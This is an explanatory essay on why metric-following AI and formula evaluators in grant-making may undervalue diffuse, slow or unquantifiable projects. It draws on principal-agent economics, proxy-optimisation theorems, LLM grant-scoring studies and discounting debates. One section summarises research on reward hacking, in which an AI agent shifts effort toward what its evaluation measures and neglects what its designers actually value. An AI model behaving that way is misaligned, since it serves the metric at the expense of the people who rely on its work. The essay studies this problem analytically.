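# Why AI evaluators that follow metrics may undervalue diffuse, long-term and hard-to-quantify projects

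## What is the claim, and which systems does it concern?

Governments, charities and online communities fund research, software and other shared projects, and they nearly always get more applications than they can fund. An evaluator is the person, group or system that scores or ranks the applicants. For most of the history of grant-making, evaluators were people, usually a committee. In the past few years, some funders have given part of the work to formulas and to AI systems, mainly large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

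Suppose one of these funders has a single grant left and two applicants. One makes a phone app whose user count has doubled in a year. The other maintains a software library, which is code that other programmers build into their own products. One such library is libxml2, which handles files in a common data format called XML. According to Hackaday's *Libxml2 Narrowly Avoids Becoming Unmaintained* (2025), web browsers and a huge number of other projects depend on it. In late 2025 it briefly lost its only maintainer. LWN, a news site for Linux and free-software developers, reported that he was an unpaid volunteer who spent several hours a week on security problems, and that the project appeared to have received about $11,000 in all, mostly in one donation from Google. Few people who open a web page have heard of libxml2. The app's maker can send the funder a chart of its users, but the library's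 maintainer has no good way of finding out who most of his users are.

The number on that chart is a metric, a quantity that someone can observe and count and that feeds the evaluator's score. Downloads and citations are metrics too. The funder cares about true value, which is what it would judge a project to be worth if it knew all the project's effects. Because it never knows them all, it gives the evaluator a proxy objective, which stands in for true value but covers only part of it. For example, if the proxy objective is "favour the project with more users", the app wins, however many products would break without the library.

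Kevin Owocki's *AI Agents and Public Goods*, published by the grants organisation Gitcoin in March 2026, turned this worry into a general claim about AI. The article surveys software agents that could read a proposal, check the applicant's record and vote on funding without human involvement. Owocki wrote that an agent that optimises for measurable metrics "might systematically undervalue projects with diffuse, long-term ...", and added that these are the very projects public goods funding is supposed to support. He listed this as a risk but gave no test, data or example, so the claim is a plausible hypothesis that needs evidence from elsewhere.

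Owocki lists gaming separately from undervaluation. Under gaming, he cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. If user counts bring in grants, some app makers will buy fake users. Undervaluation can happen without any cheating. Even when everyone is honest and every count is accurate, a funder that follows user counts will still choose the app over the library, so catching fake accounts doesn't help libxml2.

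### Why funders have to judge without prices

Most goods don't need an evaluator. If people want more bread they pay for it, and the price gives bakers a rough idea of what another loaf is worth. Public goods are different because one person can use them without leaving less for others, and nobody can easily shut other people out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives national defence, clean air and scientific ideas as examples. Open-source code like libxml2 is also a public good, since copying it uses nothing up and its licence lets anyone take it. A subscription app is not a public good, because its maker can lock out people who haven't paid.

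The encyclopedia uses an example to show why markets supply too little of such goods. Bob and Sally would each pay up to 100 for a radio station that costs 150. Together they value it at 200, so it's worth building, and if they split the cost, each comes out 25 ahead. But if Bob pays the whole 150, he loses 50, while Sally listens for free and gains 100. Whatever Sally does, Bob does better by keeping his money. The same is true for Sally, so neither pays and the station isn't built.

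This is the free-rider problem, and it tends to get worse as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes David Hume's observation that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow but a thousand people cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the burden to the rest. A project that benefits many people slightly is therefore hard to fund even before an evaluator gets involved. People are less selfish than the simple theory predicts, though, so the group usually provides too little of the good but seldom none. In laboratory versions of the problem, players typically contribute between 40% and 60% of what would be best for the group, and they give less as the game repeats.

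If a funder asks people what a public good is worth to them and bills them according to their answers, people have a reason to understate its value. Economists have designed payment schemes that make honesty the best policy, but these need large side payments to work. So a funder of public goods has to estimate their value with no price to check against.

Open-source software shows how widely the estimates can vary. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported on a Harvard Business School working paper that put the cost of rewriting all widely used open-source packages once at $4.15 billion. The paper put the cost at $8.8 trillion, more than 2,000 times as much, if every company that uses the code had to write its own. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, thought the paper seemed fundamentally flawed, though he found parts of it helpful, and noted that the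 Linux Foundation had sponsored it. Even if both figures are right, they describe a world without open source and don't help a funder estimate what another $10,000 for one library would buy.

Some funders try to make the problem easier by paying for results after the fact. Optimism, a network built on the Ethereum blockchain, does this through its Retro Funding programme, on the principle that it is easier to agree on what was useful than on what will be. dwddao, sejalrekhan97 and colleagues reviewed the programme's first four rounds in *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding* and concluded that hindsight reduces the uncertainty but does not remove it. Evaluators still struggled to determine how large an effect was, which project had caused it, and how to compare projects of different types.

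### Three properties that can come apart

Owocki's phrase combines three properties that people often treat as one. A diffuse benefit reaches so many people that each receives little, as when a city's air gets slightly cleaner. A long-term benefit arrives mostly after the evaluation is over. The standard example is basic research that finds a use thirty years later, but what counts as long-term depends on the period the evaluator considers. A formula that compares this month with last month misses a payoff that comes next year. A hard-to-quantify benefit is one for which no agreed or precise number exists. For example, the comfort a hospice chaplain brings to a dying patient has no unit of measurement, even though it reaches a single person that same afternoon.

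The chaplain's work is neither diffuse nor slow. Other projects are only diffuse or only slow. A vaccine programme is diffuse because it lowers each person's chance of infection a little, but a health agency can count the doses given and the cases before and after. A 20-year bond is slow, but the holder knows how much it will pay and when. If it makes a single payment of $1,000 at the end, it is worth about $456 today at 4% interest.

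The remedies also differ. The vaccine programme needs someone to collect the case counts and add them up. The bond needs an evaluator that gives weight to later years. Better data collection won't do much for the chaplain, because the difficulty is agreeing on what to record. Owocki's sentence joins the properties with "or", so we can't infer how an AI system treats diffuse projects from a test in which it marks down slow ones. The library is an awkward case because it has all three properties to some degree: it offers a small convenience to millions of people, its security work may pay off years later, and some attacks never happened because somebody fixed a bug.

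### Three kinds of evaluator

Owocki wrote about "an agent", but the systems now scoring projects work in quite different ways.

The simplest is a fixed formula over metrics. Open Source Observer's *S7* documents the one that its data team first proposed for a 2025 round of Optimism's Retro Funding, aimed at applications that run on the network. The formula starts from four metrics: the value of the assets people have deposited in a project, the number of transactions, the fees those transactions paid, and monthly active users. For each metric it computes the current level, the increase since the previous period, and the lower of the two periods. A project that went from 10,000 transactions to 15,000 gets 15,000 for adoption, 5,000 for growth and 10,000 for retention. The formula rescales each of these figures to run from 0 to 1, multiplies it by a weight, and combines the results:

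score = √(average of the squared weighted figures)

payment = pool × (project's score ÷ sum of all projects' scores)

Optimism could also cap the payments. Compared with an ordinary average, the squaring favours projects that are very large on one measure, although Open Source Observer says it favours balanced projects over uneven ones. Figures of 1 and 0 combine to 0.71, while two figures of 0.5 combine to 0.5.

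Anything outside the four metrics in effect has a weight of zero. To earn anything, a project also needed at least 1,000 successful transactions, 420 distinct addresses and 10 active days in the previous 180 days. libxml2 doesn't run on a blockchain, so it would score nothing. But Optimism designed the round to increase activity on its network, and a sister round in the same season rewarded tools for their usefulness to developers. Carl of Open Source Observer explained in *Retro Funding S7* that members would vote that season on the scoring algorithms instead of the projects, so people were still involved, but less directly. *The Legitimacy Engine*, an essay on algorithmic funding, argues that a funder who makes transaction fees the main metric has already declared that transaction volume is what matters.

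An LLM that reads proposals works from text. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) had six models score 2,267 applications to two British research councils, without user or citation counts as separate inputs. They based the instructions on the councils' published criteria, which include vision, approach, the team's capability and whether the costs are justified. They then averaged up to ten scores per application, varying the wording each time. Thelwall and colleagues stress that there is no gold standard for the quality of a proposal. The human reviewers' scores correlated with one another at only about 0.24, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. An LLM's score can therefore be compared with reviewers' opinions, but not with a proposal's true value.

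Funders are taking an interest in this kind of evaluator. The la Caixa Foundation in Spain already uses LLMs to flag weak proposals for a quick human check. UKRI, Britain's public research funder, plans a trial that will compare AI assessments of past applications with the decisions people made. The Estonian Research Council also plans a test. According to ERR News' *Prorector*, Mari Moora, vice rector for research at the University of Tartu, wants the council to check that AI treats high-risk and unconventional ideas fairly, and she fears that researchers will start writing for the algorithm. Her worry is close to Owocki's, but it concerns unusual work, which may or may not be hard to quantify.

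An LLM evaluator can also fail because people choose to ask it a bad question, even when no metric is involved. In 2025 a staff member of the US Department of Government Efficiency pasted descriptions of humanities grants into ChatGPT and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), without defining the term for the model. The government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, and in May 2026 a federal judge ruled the cancellations unconstitutional, as IBTimes UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants* reported.

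Engineers also train models to imitate human judgements. In Deep Funding, an Ethereum scheme, jurors compare a small sample of projects and competing models extend those comparisons to thousands more. The proxy objective is agreement with the jurors. A model that imitates them well could rank libxml2 far above a popular app if they understand what libxml2 does, but it will probably undervalue libxml2 as they do if they have never heard of it.

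The fixed formula is entirely metric-driven. An LLM is metric-driven only to the extent that the numbers an applicant quotes improve its assessment, or that it is instructed to look for them. Whether an imitation model is metric-driven depends on whether its inputs are counts and whether the jurors themselves relied on counts. Evidence that Optimism's formula ignores some kind of project is therefore not evidence that an LLM would.

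### What the claim needs in order to be true

Owocki's sentence raises several separate questions. One is whether the objective omits part of what the funder values. A score with no term for "other products depend on this" leaves out the library's main benefit, and perfect data wouldn't fix that. Another is whether the value is lost in measurement. A funder may include that term in the objective and then find that nobody has a reliable list of which products use the library.

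Whether real evaluators show the bias has to be tested, and a test for undervaluing needs a standard of comparison. Nobody observes true value, so a tester needs a substitute, such as an expert panel's verdict, a project's outcome years later, or a pair of invented proposals that differ in only one respect. It is also important to compare AI evaluators with a human committee. If the committee also prefers the app with the rising chart, the neglect is real, but AI didn't introduce it.

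Whether anyone can repair the fault probably depends on where the evaluation missed the value. A better map of software dependencies would help libxml2. The hospice chaplain would need the funder to decide, before anyone measures anything, that comfort counts and roughly how much.

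## Why does an optimiser neglect what its metric leaves out?

Economists had already worked out much of the answer for human employees. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill the basic skills in the tests and spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Both predictions can come true, because a bonus changes both how hard people work and what they work on. The usual models of the time gave the employee a single task, so they left out the second effect.

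### Why a weaker incentive can be better

In the model, a teacher divides effort between tested and untested skills. The school values both but can measure only the tested ones, so it offers a fixed wage plus a bonus for those. Suppose that each extra unit of effort on tested skills takes d units of effort away from untested ones. The best bonus is then

bonus = (value of tested effort − d × value of untested effort) ÷ (1 + risk term)

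Here "value" means what one more unit of effort is worth to the school. The risk term grows with the noise in the test scores and with the teacher's dislike of uncertain pay. If we ignore this term and assume that a unit of either kind of effort is worth 1, the school should pay a bonus of 1 when d is 0, 0.5 when d is 0.5, and nothing when d is 1. When d is above 1, the best bonus is negative, even though the school wants the tested skills taught. If teaching one kind of skill makes it easier to teach the other, d is negative and the bonus should be larger than 1. The case for a weak incentive therefore depends on how much the two tasks compete for the same effort.

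Holmstrom and Milgrom's starkest case is a home-renovation contractor. The homeowner can check whether the work finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the contractor will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and doesn't mind how it is divided, but that the job is worthless if none of that work goes into the unmeasured part. If the homeowner pays a flat fee, the contractor will divide the work sensibly when asked. Any bonus for speed, however small, moves all the contractor's effort to speed. A flat fee is therefore best even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom thought this could explain why deadline bonuses are rare in home renovation and common in commercial construction, where buyers find it easier to specify and check quality.

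The trade-off is even stricter with grant money than with a teacher's effort, since a dollar given to the app can't go to the library. But the economists' remedy doesn't carry over directly. A weak bonus works because the teacher is willing to teach writing anyway, and a formula has no such motivation. If Optimism halved every weight in its formula, every project's score would halve but every payment would stay the same. To weaken the incentive, a funder has to make payments depend less on the score, for example by reserving part of the budget for projects that the metric misses.

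### What happens when nothing holds the optimiser back

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an optimiser whose only goal is the objective people give it. People care about L attributes of the world but describe only J of them, where J is less than L, so the proxy objective depends on those J alone. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited and each attribute has a lower bound. The optimiser gradually changes the world until the proxy is as high as the resources allow.

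According to Theorem 1, if this process settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lower bound. The proof doesn't assume bad data or cheating. Suppose the process has settled and some omitted attribute is still above its lower bound. Reducing that attribute slightly frees resources, which the optimiser can use to increase an attribute that the proxy includes, and this raises the proxy. So the original state didn't have the highest possible proxy, and the process can't have settled there.

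Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this result isn't surprising and that the final state may not even be a bad one. People lose little if they can live comfortably with an attribute at its lower bound. Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which they lose a lot. The first is that a big enough change to the world in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for any level of value you choose, the set of states that are both possible and at least that good must be compact, which here means that it doesn't stretch away to infinity. This holds, for example, when each further unit of an attribute adds less and less value for the resources it uses, given some technical conditions. The second condition is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. When both conditions hold, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true value below the chosen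 level, whichever attributes the designers included and whatever algorithm they used.

Their example is a system that recommends videos or posts. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true value is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Ad revenue is easy to measure, while community well-being is extremely hard. The designers put only ad revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. The site begins with a chronological or random ranking, so diversity and well-being are high. The starting numbers below are chosen for illustration:

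| Stage | Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout. True value rises with it to 20, the highest possible total, and then falls below its starting point. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own simulations, true value ended below its starting point for every pair of attributes they used as the proxy. A designer who watched only the proxy would see no reason to stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show, however, that people can do better if they keep revising the proxy along the way.

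With these numbers, the damage is limited because the optimiser stops reducing diversity at zero. The resource limit applies to squared values, so pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. The unlimited losses in Theorem 2 require an attribute that can keep falling and freeing resources indefinitely.

### Dividing a budget

Dividing grant money involves the same mathematics. Suppose that a project which receives x dollars does √x units of good, so that each extra dollar does a little less than the one before. An evaluator has 100 to spend and gives project i a weight w_i. It chooses the grants that make the sum of w_i√x_i as large as possible. At the best division, moving a dollar from one project to another can't raise the total, so w_i ÷ (2√x_i) has to be the same for every project. Solving for the grants gives

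x_i = 100 × w_i² ÷ (sum of all the squared weights)

Now suppose the app and the library are equally valuable. With the correct weights of 1 and 1, each gets 50, and together they do 14.1 units of good. If the evaluator counts only half of the library's value, the squared weights are 1 and 0.25, so the app gets 80 and the library gets 20. The library loses more than half of its grant, but total good falls by only about 5%, to 13.4. If the evaluator gives the library no weight at all, the app gets all 100 and does 10 units of good, a loss of about 29%. The loss between the best state and the end state in the recommender example is also about 29%, because it is the same problem with squared attributes in place of dollars.

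*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) proves a more general version for AI agents that divide limited effort among several kinds of quality. It assumes the agent follows partly its evaluation and partly what its designers want. If the mix is half and half, a kind of quality the evaluation omits keeps half its true weight, as the library does when it gets 20. The omitted kinds get too little effort or, at best, the right amount.

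They call this outcome a structural equilibrium that no alignment method avoids. The proof assumes that the evaluation pulls the agent's weights away from the true ones, so it shows the consequences of that pull but isn't evidence of how strong the pull is in real systems. They also claim, in a corollary, that a measured quality gets too little effort whenever the evaluation gives it less than its true weight. This is too strong, because with a fixed budget only the relative weights matter. If the evaluation credits the app with 0.9 of its true value and omits the library, the half-and-half agent uses weights of 0.95 and 0.5, and the app gets 78 of the 100.

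Wang and Huang also show when an agent abandons a task completely. The square root is infinitely steep at zero, so the first cents add good at a very high rate, and any project with some weight gets some money. Real grants often don't work this way, because a few dollars don't buy a maintainer's working day. If a project's good grows as log(1 + x/50) instead, the library gets nothing once its weight falls to a third of the app's.

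### When the funding is all or nothing

Many funders instead rank the applicants and fund those above a cut-off. If the whole 100 goes to the project with the higher score, a library with a weight of 0.99 gets nothing, whereas it would get 49.5 under the smooth division.

When the two projects are equally valuable, the 29% loss comes from funding only one of them, since either project alone does 10 units of good. The wrong weight only determines which project goes unfunded, and that will be the library in every round.

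The wrong weight can cause a large loss when the library is the better project. If the library is worth 1.9 times as much as the app but the evaluator counts only half of that, the library scores 0.95 against the app's 1 and loses. The funder gets 10 units of good when it could have had 19, a loss of 47%. Under the smooth division, the same mistake loses about 5%. If the library were worth more than twice as much as the app, it would still win and nothing would be lost. A cut-off therefore does the most harm to projects that should win by a moderate margin.

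### How much of this applies to a real grant round

The theorems assume that omitted attributes compete with included ones for resources. But a funder chooses among projects, each with its own mixture of measured and unmeasured value. If the projects with the most users also do the most unmeasured good, an evaluator that ranks by number of users will pick them. If user numbers and unmeasured good are unrelated, the evaluator will still pick projects with an average amount of unmeasured good. The funder then misses the chance to pick better projects, but unmeasured good doesn't fall to the lower bound.

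Suppose that measured and unmeasured value have a correlation of 0.5 and a roughly straight-line relationship. A project two standard deviations above the mean on the metric will then be, on average, one standard deviation above the mean in unmeasured value. With a correlation of −0.5, it will be one below. Among software libraries, downloads probably rise with the number of products that depend on the code. Comparing a library with an app is less reliable, because the app's users are visible and most of the library's aren't. So the optimiser may mainly neglect whole types of project, even if its metric ranks projects of the same type reasonably well.

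As long as the library has some weight, diminishing returns limit how much money shifts to the app, because each extra dollar adds less to the app's score. If good grows with the logarithm of the grant, which flattens faster than the square root, a library at half weight still gets a third of the budget. At zero weight, the app gets the whole budget, and diminishing returns make the loss worse because the app can hardly use the extra money. If returns didn't diminish at all, giving everything to one of two equally valuable projects would do as much good as splitting the money.

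The strength of the optimisation, meaning how strictly the evaluator acts on its scores, also matters. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) represents this strength as a number, k, which is zero or more. In one version, options that start out equally likely end up with probabilities proportional to e^(k × score). If the app scores 1 and the library 0.5, the library's chance of the grant falls from 50% at k = 0 to 38% at k = 1 and below 1% at k = 10, even though its score stays the same.

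Cross and colleagues also studied proxies that include every attribute but weigh them wrongly, partly in response to Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), which discusses when maximising a proxy does harm. By their account, Neth found Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model insightful but too narrow, since a proxy can be sensitive to everything people care about and still be too simple. In one example, a restaurant's AI system has accurate data on both meals served and customer satisfaction, and its objective rises with each. Cross and colleagues prove that some objectives of this kind still lead it to sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. But they don't show how likely a designer is to end up with such an objective, and a wrong weight need not do much harm, since halving one in the budget example caused a loss of just 5%.

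A single grant round is far from the limit that these theorems describe. The evaluator ranks a fixed list of proposals once. It can't invent a project that has a few more users but none of the unmeasured value, and if it wrongly rejects the library, the worst direct result is that the library gets no grant from this funder. The theorems are a better guide to many rounds, over which the list can change.

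### When applicants adapt

The calculations so far treat the proposals as given, but applicants learn what wins and adapt. Someone who maintains a software library for a few hours a week can spend that time on security fixes or on features that attract downloads. If grants depend on downloads, the maintainer has the same kind of incentive as Holmstrom and Milgrom's teacher, and favours the features. The funder then gets less of the work it doesn't measure, even though the maintainer hasn't cheated.

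*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this process for scientific papers, in a version where reviewers also adapt. Authors choose between exploratory research and research they design to get accepted. Reviewers choose between checking a paper carefully and relying on easily spotted signs of merit, such as a familiar structure. Authors and reviewers can be people or AI systems, and an AI system can do either kind of review.

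In the main example, an accepted paper is worth 1 to its author. In the same units, the effort of producing a paper is 0.2 for exploratory work and 0.1 for acceptance-oriented work. Careful reviewers accept 65% of exploratory papers and 45% of the others, so the average net value to the author is 0.45 for exploratory work and 0.35 for acceptance-oriented work. When reviewers rely on easily checked signs instead, the acceptance rates swap and the net values become 0.25 and 0.55. The two kinds of work have equal net value when a quarter of reviews rely on these signs, so authors can start to abandon exploration while most reviews are still careful.

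Acceptance-oriented papers add to reviewers' workload, so careful checking takes more effort. Once more than half the authors write such papers, reviewers do better relying on signs that are easy to check. Each group's choice then reinforces the other's. The model has two stable outcomes, one with exploration and careful reviews and one with neither. When both groups adjust at the same speed, about a third of the starting points that Liu and colleagues tested led to careful review.

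Both outcomes have an acceptance rate of 65%, so a count of published papers would show no difference. Scientific value per submission is 0.65 in the careful outcome and 0.39 in the other, which is 40% lower. But this gap depends on assuming that an accepted exploratory paper is worth 1 and an accepted paper of the other kind is worth 0.6. When Liu and colleagues changed 0.6 to 1.2, everyone in the model behaved exactly as before, but the second outcome became the better one, at 0.78. The model shows how a community could get stuck with low-effort reviewing, but it assumes the resulting harm rather than demonstrating it.

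The model also makes the strong assumptions that there are only two ways to do research and two ways to review it, and that people gradually copy whichever works out better for them. Its numbers are illustrative and don't come from any real conference. The basic model also has no limit on how many papers reviewers can accept, whereas a funder always has a budget. When Liu and colleagues added a limit, reviewing stayed careful from one of their starting points, but about a quarter of authors still wrote for acceptance because it took less effort. When they removed the effect of authors' choices on reviewers, both starting points they tested led to careful review.

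An LLM doesn't get tired when more proposals arrive, but a funder that scores everything with a fixed formula relies from the start on the easily checked signs that overloaded reviewers drift towards. In Liu and colleagues' example, exploration then has a payoff of 0.25 from the first round, compared with 0.55 for the alternative. For exploration to have the higher payoff again, the funder would have to give more than three quarters of submissions a careful review that decides the outcome.

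Applicants to a real fund can also stop applying, which authors in the model can't do. A library maintainer who expects to lose may not spend a weekend on the form. The fund could then receive as many proposals as before, but from a narrower set of projects, and even an evaluator that ranked them all correctly would have no library to choose.

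## How do diffuse, slow and hard-to-quantify benefits drop out of a score?

The budget examples assumed that the evaluator counted only half of the library's value, or none of it, but didn't explain why. An evaluator can miss benefits even when the funder wants everything counted. It misses diffuse, slow and hard-to-quantify benefits in different ways, and each is easiest to see in a worked example with simple arithmetic. The figures in these examples are illustrations, not estimates for real projects.

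### Benefits too thin to detect

One way to find out whether a project helps people is a randomised controlled trial. Researchers offer the project to one randomly chosen group, withhold it from another, and compare the two. The groups will differ a little even if the project does nothing, because people's lives vary for other reasons. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. If the project really raises the average outcome by b, then a trial with an 80% chance of a significant result needs about

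n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ b²

people in each group. Here σ is the standard deviation of people's outcomes, a measure of how much they vary. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance.

Take two projects that each do $1 million of good. One helps 10,000 people by $100 each, and the other helps a million people by $1 each. If σ is $100, a trial of the concentrated project needs 16 people per group, and a trial of the diffuse one needs about 157,000. The diffuse project's benefit per person is 100 times smaller, and the formula squares that benefit, so the trial has to be 10,000 times larger. If it costs $10 to survey each person, the diffuse project's trial costs about $3.1 million, about three times the value of the project's benefits.

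A funder is unlikely to pay for a study that large. With a more realistic 1,000 people per group, the diffuse project has about a 6% chance of a significant result, compared with 5% for a project with no effect. An evaluator that counts only significant effects will therefore usually credit only the concentrated project.

That rule causes much of the problem. A result that isn't significant doesn't mean the benefit is zero, and the small trial's estimate would still be right on average. An evaluator could report its best estimate of the diffuse project's benefit, give or take about $4.5 million, and let the funder decide how to use such an imprecise figure. The noise matters as much as the number of beneficiaries. If researchers could cut σ to $10, perhaps by comparing each person with their own past, about 1,600 people per group would be enough.

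Many public goods also lack a comparison group, because nobody can withhold them. A researcher can't give libxml2 to only half the people who open web pages. *Effective Altruism and Its Critics*, by Gabriel, discusses the same limit in foreign aid. Many members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, rely on randomised trials. Gabriel cites the philosopher Peter Singer, who accepts that trials suit only interventions that can be tried on a small scale, in hundreds or thousands of individuals or villages. Gabriel points out that this excludes country-wide programmes, national advocacy and longer-term projects.

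Even when the total benefit is known, an evaluator has to divide the credit for it. A browser worth 100 might depend on 50 libraries, all of them indispensable. If the evaluator scores each library by what people would lose without it, each gets 100 and the scores add up to 5,000. If it credits only the visible product, the browser gets 100 and the libraries get nothing. An equal split among the libraries gives each of them 2. These shares add up to 100, but a developer can nearly double her credit by splitting one library into two.

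Asking what people would lose can also give too little credit. If two maintainers can each fix a security hole, it would still get fixed even if one of them left, so each scores zero, although losing both would leave the hole open. The same problem arises with donations. Gabriel thinks that if a small donor stopped giving to one of effective altruism's top charities, a large donor would very likely fill the gap, so the small donor's money mostly frees up the large donor's.

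### Benefits that arrive after the window closes

A slow project can have a large, visible benefit and still score zero. If it produces 1 unit of good a year from year 6 to year 25, it produces 20 units in total, but an evaluator that measures only the first two years records none of them. Unless the evaluator can predict later benefits from early signs, it ignores any benefit after year 2, whether it comes in year 3 or year 25.

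This cut-off differs from discounting, in which a funder deliberately gives later benefits less weight. With a discount rate of r, a benefit of 1 that arrives in year t counts as 1 ÷ (1 + r)^t. The slow project is then worth 12.8 at a rate of 3% and 7.6 at 7%. A quick project that produces 3 units in each of the first two years and then stops would score 6 in the two-year window, while the slow project would score 0. At a 7% discount rate, however, the quick project is worth 5.4, less than the slow project's 7.6. The quick project is the better choice only if the funder's discount rate is above about 10%.

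A short window can also reverse the ranking of two projects that both start producing benefits immediately. Gabriel imagines a donor who can pay contractors to build a village's water system or help the villagers build their own. The contractors' system works better at first, but the villagers may value their own system more and so maintain it for longer. Suppose, for illustration, that the contractors' system provides 10 units of benefit a year for 5 years and the villagers' system provides 8 units a year for 15 years. After two years, the contractors' system has provided 20 units and the villagers' system 16. Over their full lives, the totals are 50 and 120, or 41 and 73 at a discount rate of 7%.

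Funders usually choose a window because a budget year or a grant round has to end at some point. That reason has no bearing on how much benefits in year 6 matter.

### Is it right to discount the future?

Economists and philosophers disagree about how much later benefits should count. Greaves surveys the debate in *Discounting for climate change*. In the standard framework, a planner adds up everyone's well-being at each moment, multiplies the total by a factor for how much that moment counts, and sums the results over time. A planner who thinks well-being matters equally whenever it occurs sets the factor to 1 throughout. If the factor falls solely because time has passed, the planner has a pure time preference.

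Even a planner without one may discount money and goods. If people in 2076 are richer than people today, an extra dollar will do less for them. The usual formula, the Ramsey equation, combines the two reasons:

discount rate = pure time preference + (elasticity × growth rate of consumption)

The elasticity describes how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. At an elasticity of 1, a dollar does half as much good for someone who is twice as rich. With that elasticity, consumption growth of 2% a year and no pure time preference, the discount rate is 2%.

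Most of the ethical argument is about pure time preference. Those who want it to be zero or nearly zero argue that a year of illness is just as bad for someone born in 2100 as for someone alive now. They may allow a small discount for the chance that nobody will be alive to benefit. Others hold that a planner should respect the choices people actually make, and that market interest rates show how strongly people prefer things sooner. One objection is that people not yet born can't take part in today's markets. One can also defend partiality directly, on the grounds that we owe more to our children than to distant descendants, just as we owe more to our families than to strangers.

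Tarsney (2017), in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, rejects the use of any discount rate for climate policy. He concludes that both the ethical case for discounting, based on pure time preference, and the economic case, which uses the passage of time as a proxy for growth, work poorly over the long periods involved. A discount rate based on that proxy goes wrong if growth stops, or if the benefit is something that richer people need no less, such as a stable climate.

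A slow project's value depends heavily on the discount rate. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* describes how the Biden administration replaced the US government's rates of 7% for investment and 3% for consumption with a single rate of 2% in 2023. The Office of Management and Budget withdrew that guidance in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The slow project was therefore worth 14.8 under the 2023 guidance, and is now worth 12.8 at 3% or 7.6 at 7%. The gap is much larger over longer periods. A benefit of 1,000 that arrives in a hundred years is worth 138 today at 2%, 52 at 3% and about 1 at 7%.

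A funder may have good reasons for any of these rates, but it has to choose one, and people can argue with its choice. A two-year window, or an LLM that happens to score quick results higher, can have a similar effect without anybody choosing it.

### Benefits with no number

A hospice could buy a pump that delivers pain relief, or it could hire a chaplain. The funder scores each project for health and for comfort and adds the two scores. The pump gets 7 for health and 1 for comfort, a total of 8. The chaplain gets 1 for health, and the box for comfort is blank because nobody has a figure. The result depends on how the evaluator fills in the blank:

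| Entry for the chaplain's comfort score | Chaplain's total | Against the pump's 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | Loses |
| 3, the average of the projects with a figure | 4 | Loses |
| A range from 4 to 12, from hospice staff | 5 to 13 | Undecided |

Entering zero for a benefit that nobody has measured treats an unknown value as no value. Government agencies can make this mistake when they weigh the costs of a regulation against its benefits. The Center for Effective Government's *Comments on OMB's Guidelines for Cost-Benefit Analysis* warned that agencies often find it extremely difficult to put a monetary value on a benefit, which can tilt the analysis towards doing nothing. Its example was a proposed rule to protect the trillions of fish and other aquatic creatures that power plants suck in and kill each year. The new equipment has a known cost, but most of the fish have no price.

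Entering the average can misstate the comfort the chaplain provides, though it seems fairer, because the average comes from projects where somebody could measure comfort, and these may be unlike the chaplain's work. It also gives applicants a reason to withhold low figures. If the average is 3, an applicant who knows that the true figure is 2 scores higher by leaving the box blank.

A range better reflects what the evaluator knows. If the staff had said 4 to 6, the chaplain's total would be between 5 and 7, and the pump would win whatever the true figure was. With a range of 4 to 12, someone has to choose which figure to use. A cautious funder that uses the bottom of the range picks the pump, while a funder that uses the midpoint picks the chaplain, who scores 9 against the pump's 8. If a formula calculates the scores, the programmer may end up making that choice.

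Sometimes a score omits a benefit because the funder hasn't thought of it. Health economists often count disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which combine years lost to early death with years lived in poor health. Gabriel compares two national plans against HIV/AIDS. One spends everything on condoms, while the other spends 90% on condoms and 10% on antiretroviral drugs for people who already have the virus. If condoms prevent far more harm per dollar, the first plan saves more lives. Yet most of the governments and populations affected have rejected plans that leave patients untreated. Gabriel suggests one reason is that people value hope, and may prefer a society where they can expect treatment if they fall ill. A count of DALYs would omit that hope even if the funder had more data on infections.

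### Values that may not fit on one scale

Everything in the table depends on the assumption that comfort and health belong on the same scale. Greaves points out that this is a substantial assumption, because it requires a correct rate for trading off one kind of good against another. Some philosophers deny that such a rate always exists, and call values that lack one incommensurable.

One argument for this view is that a funder who knows everything about the pump and the chaplain might still judge that neither is better. If the two were exactly equal, any small improvement to the pump, such as a $1 price cut, would make it the better choice. Many people would say that the cheaper pump still isn't better than the chaplain. If they are right, the two were never equal, and no pair of scores can describe how they compare, because any two scores are either equal or one is higher.

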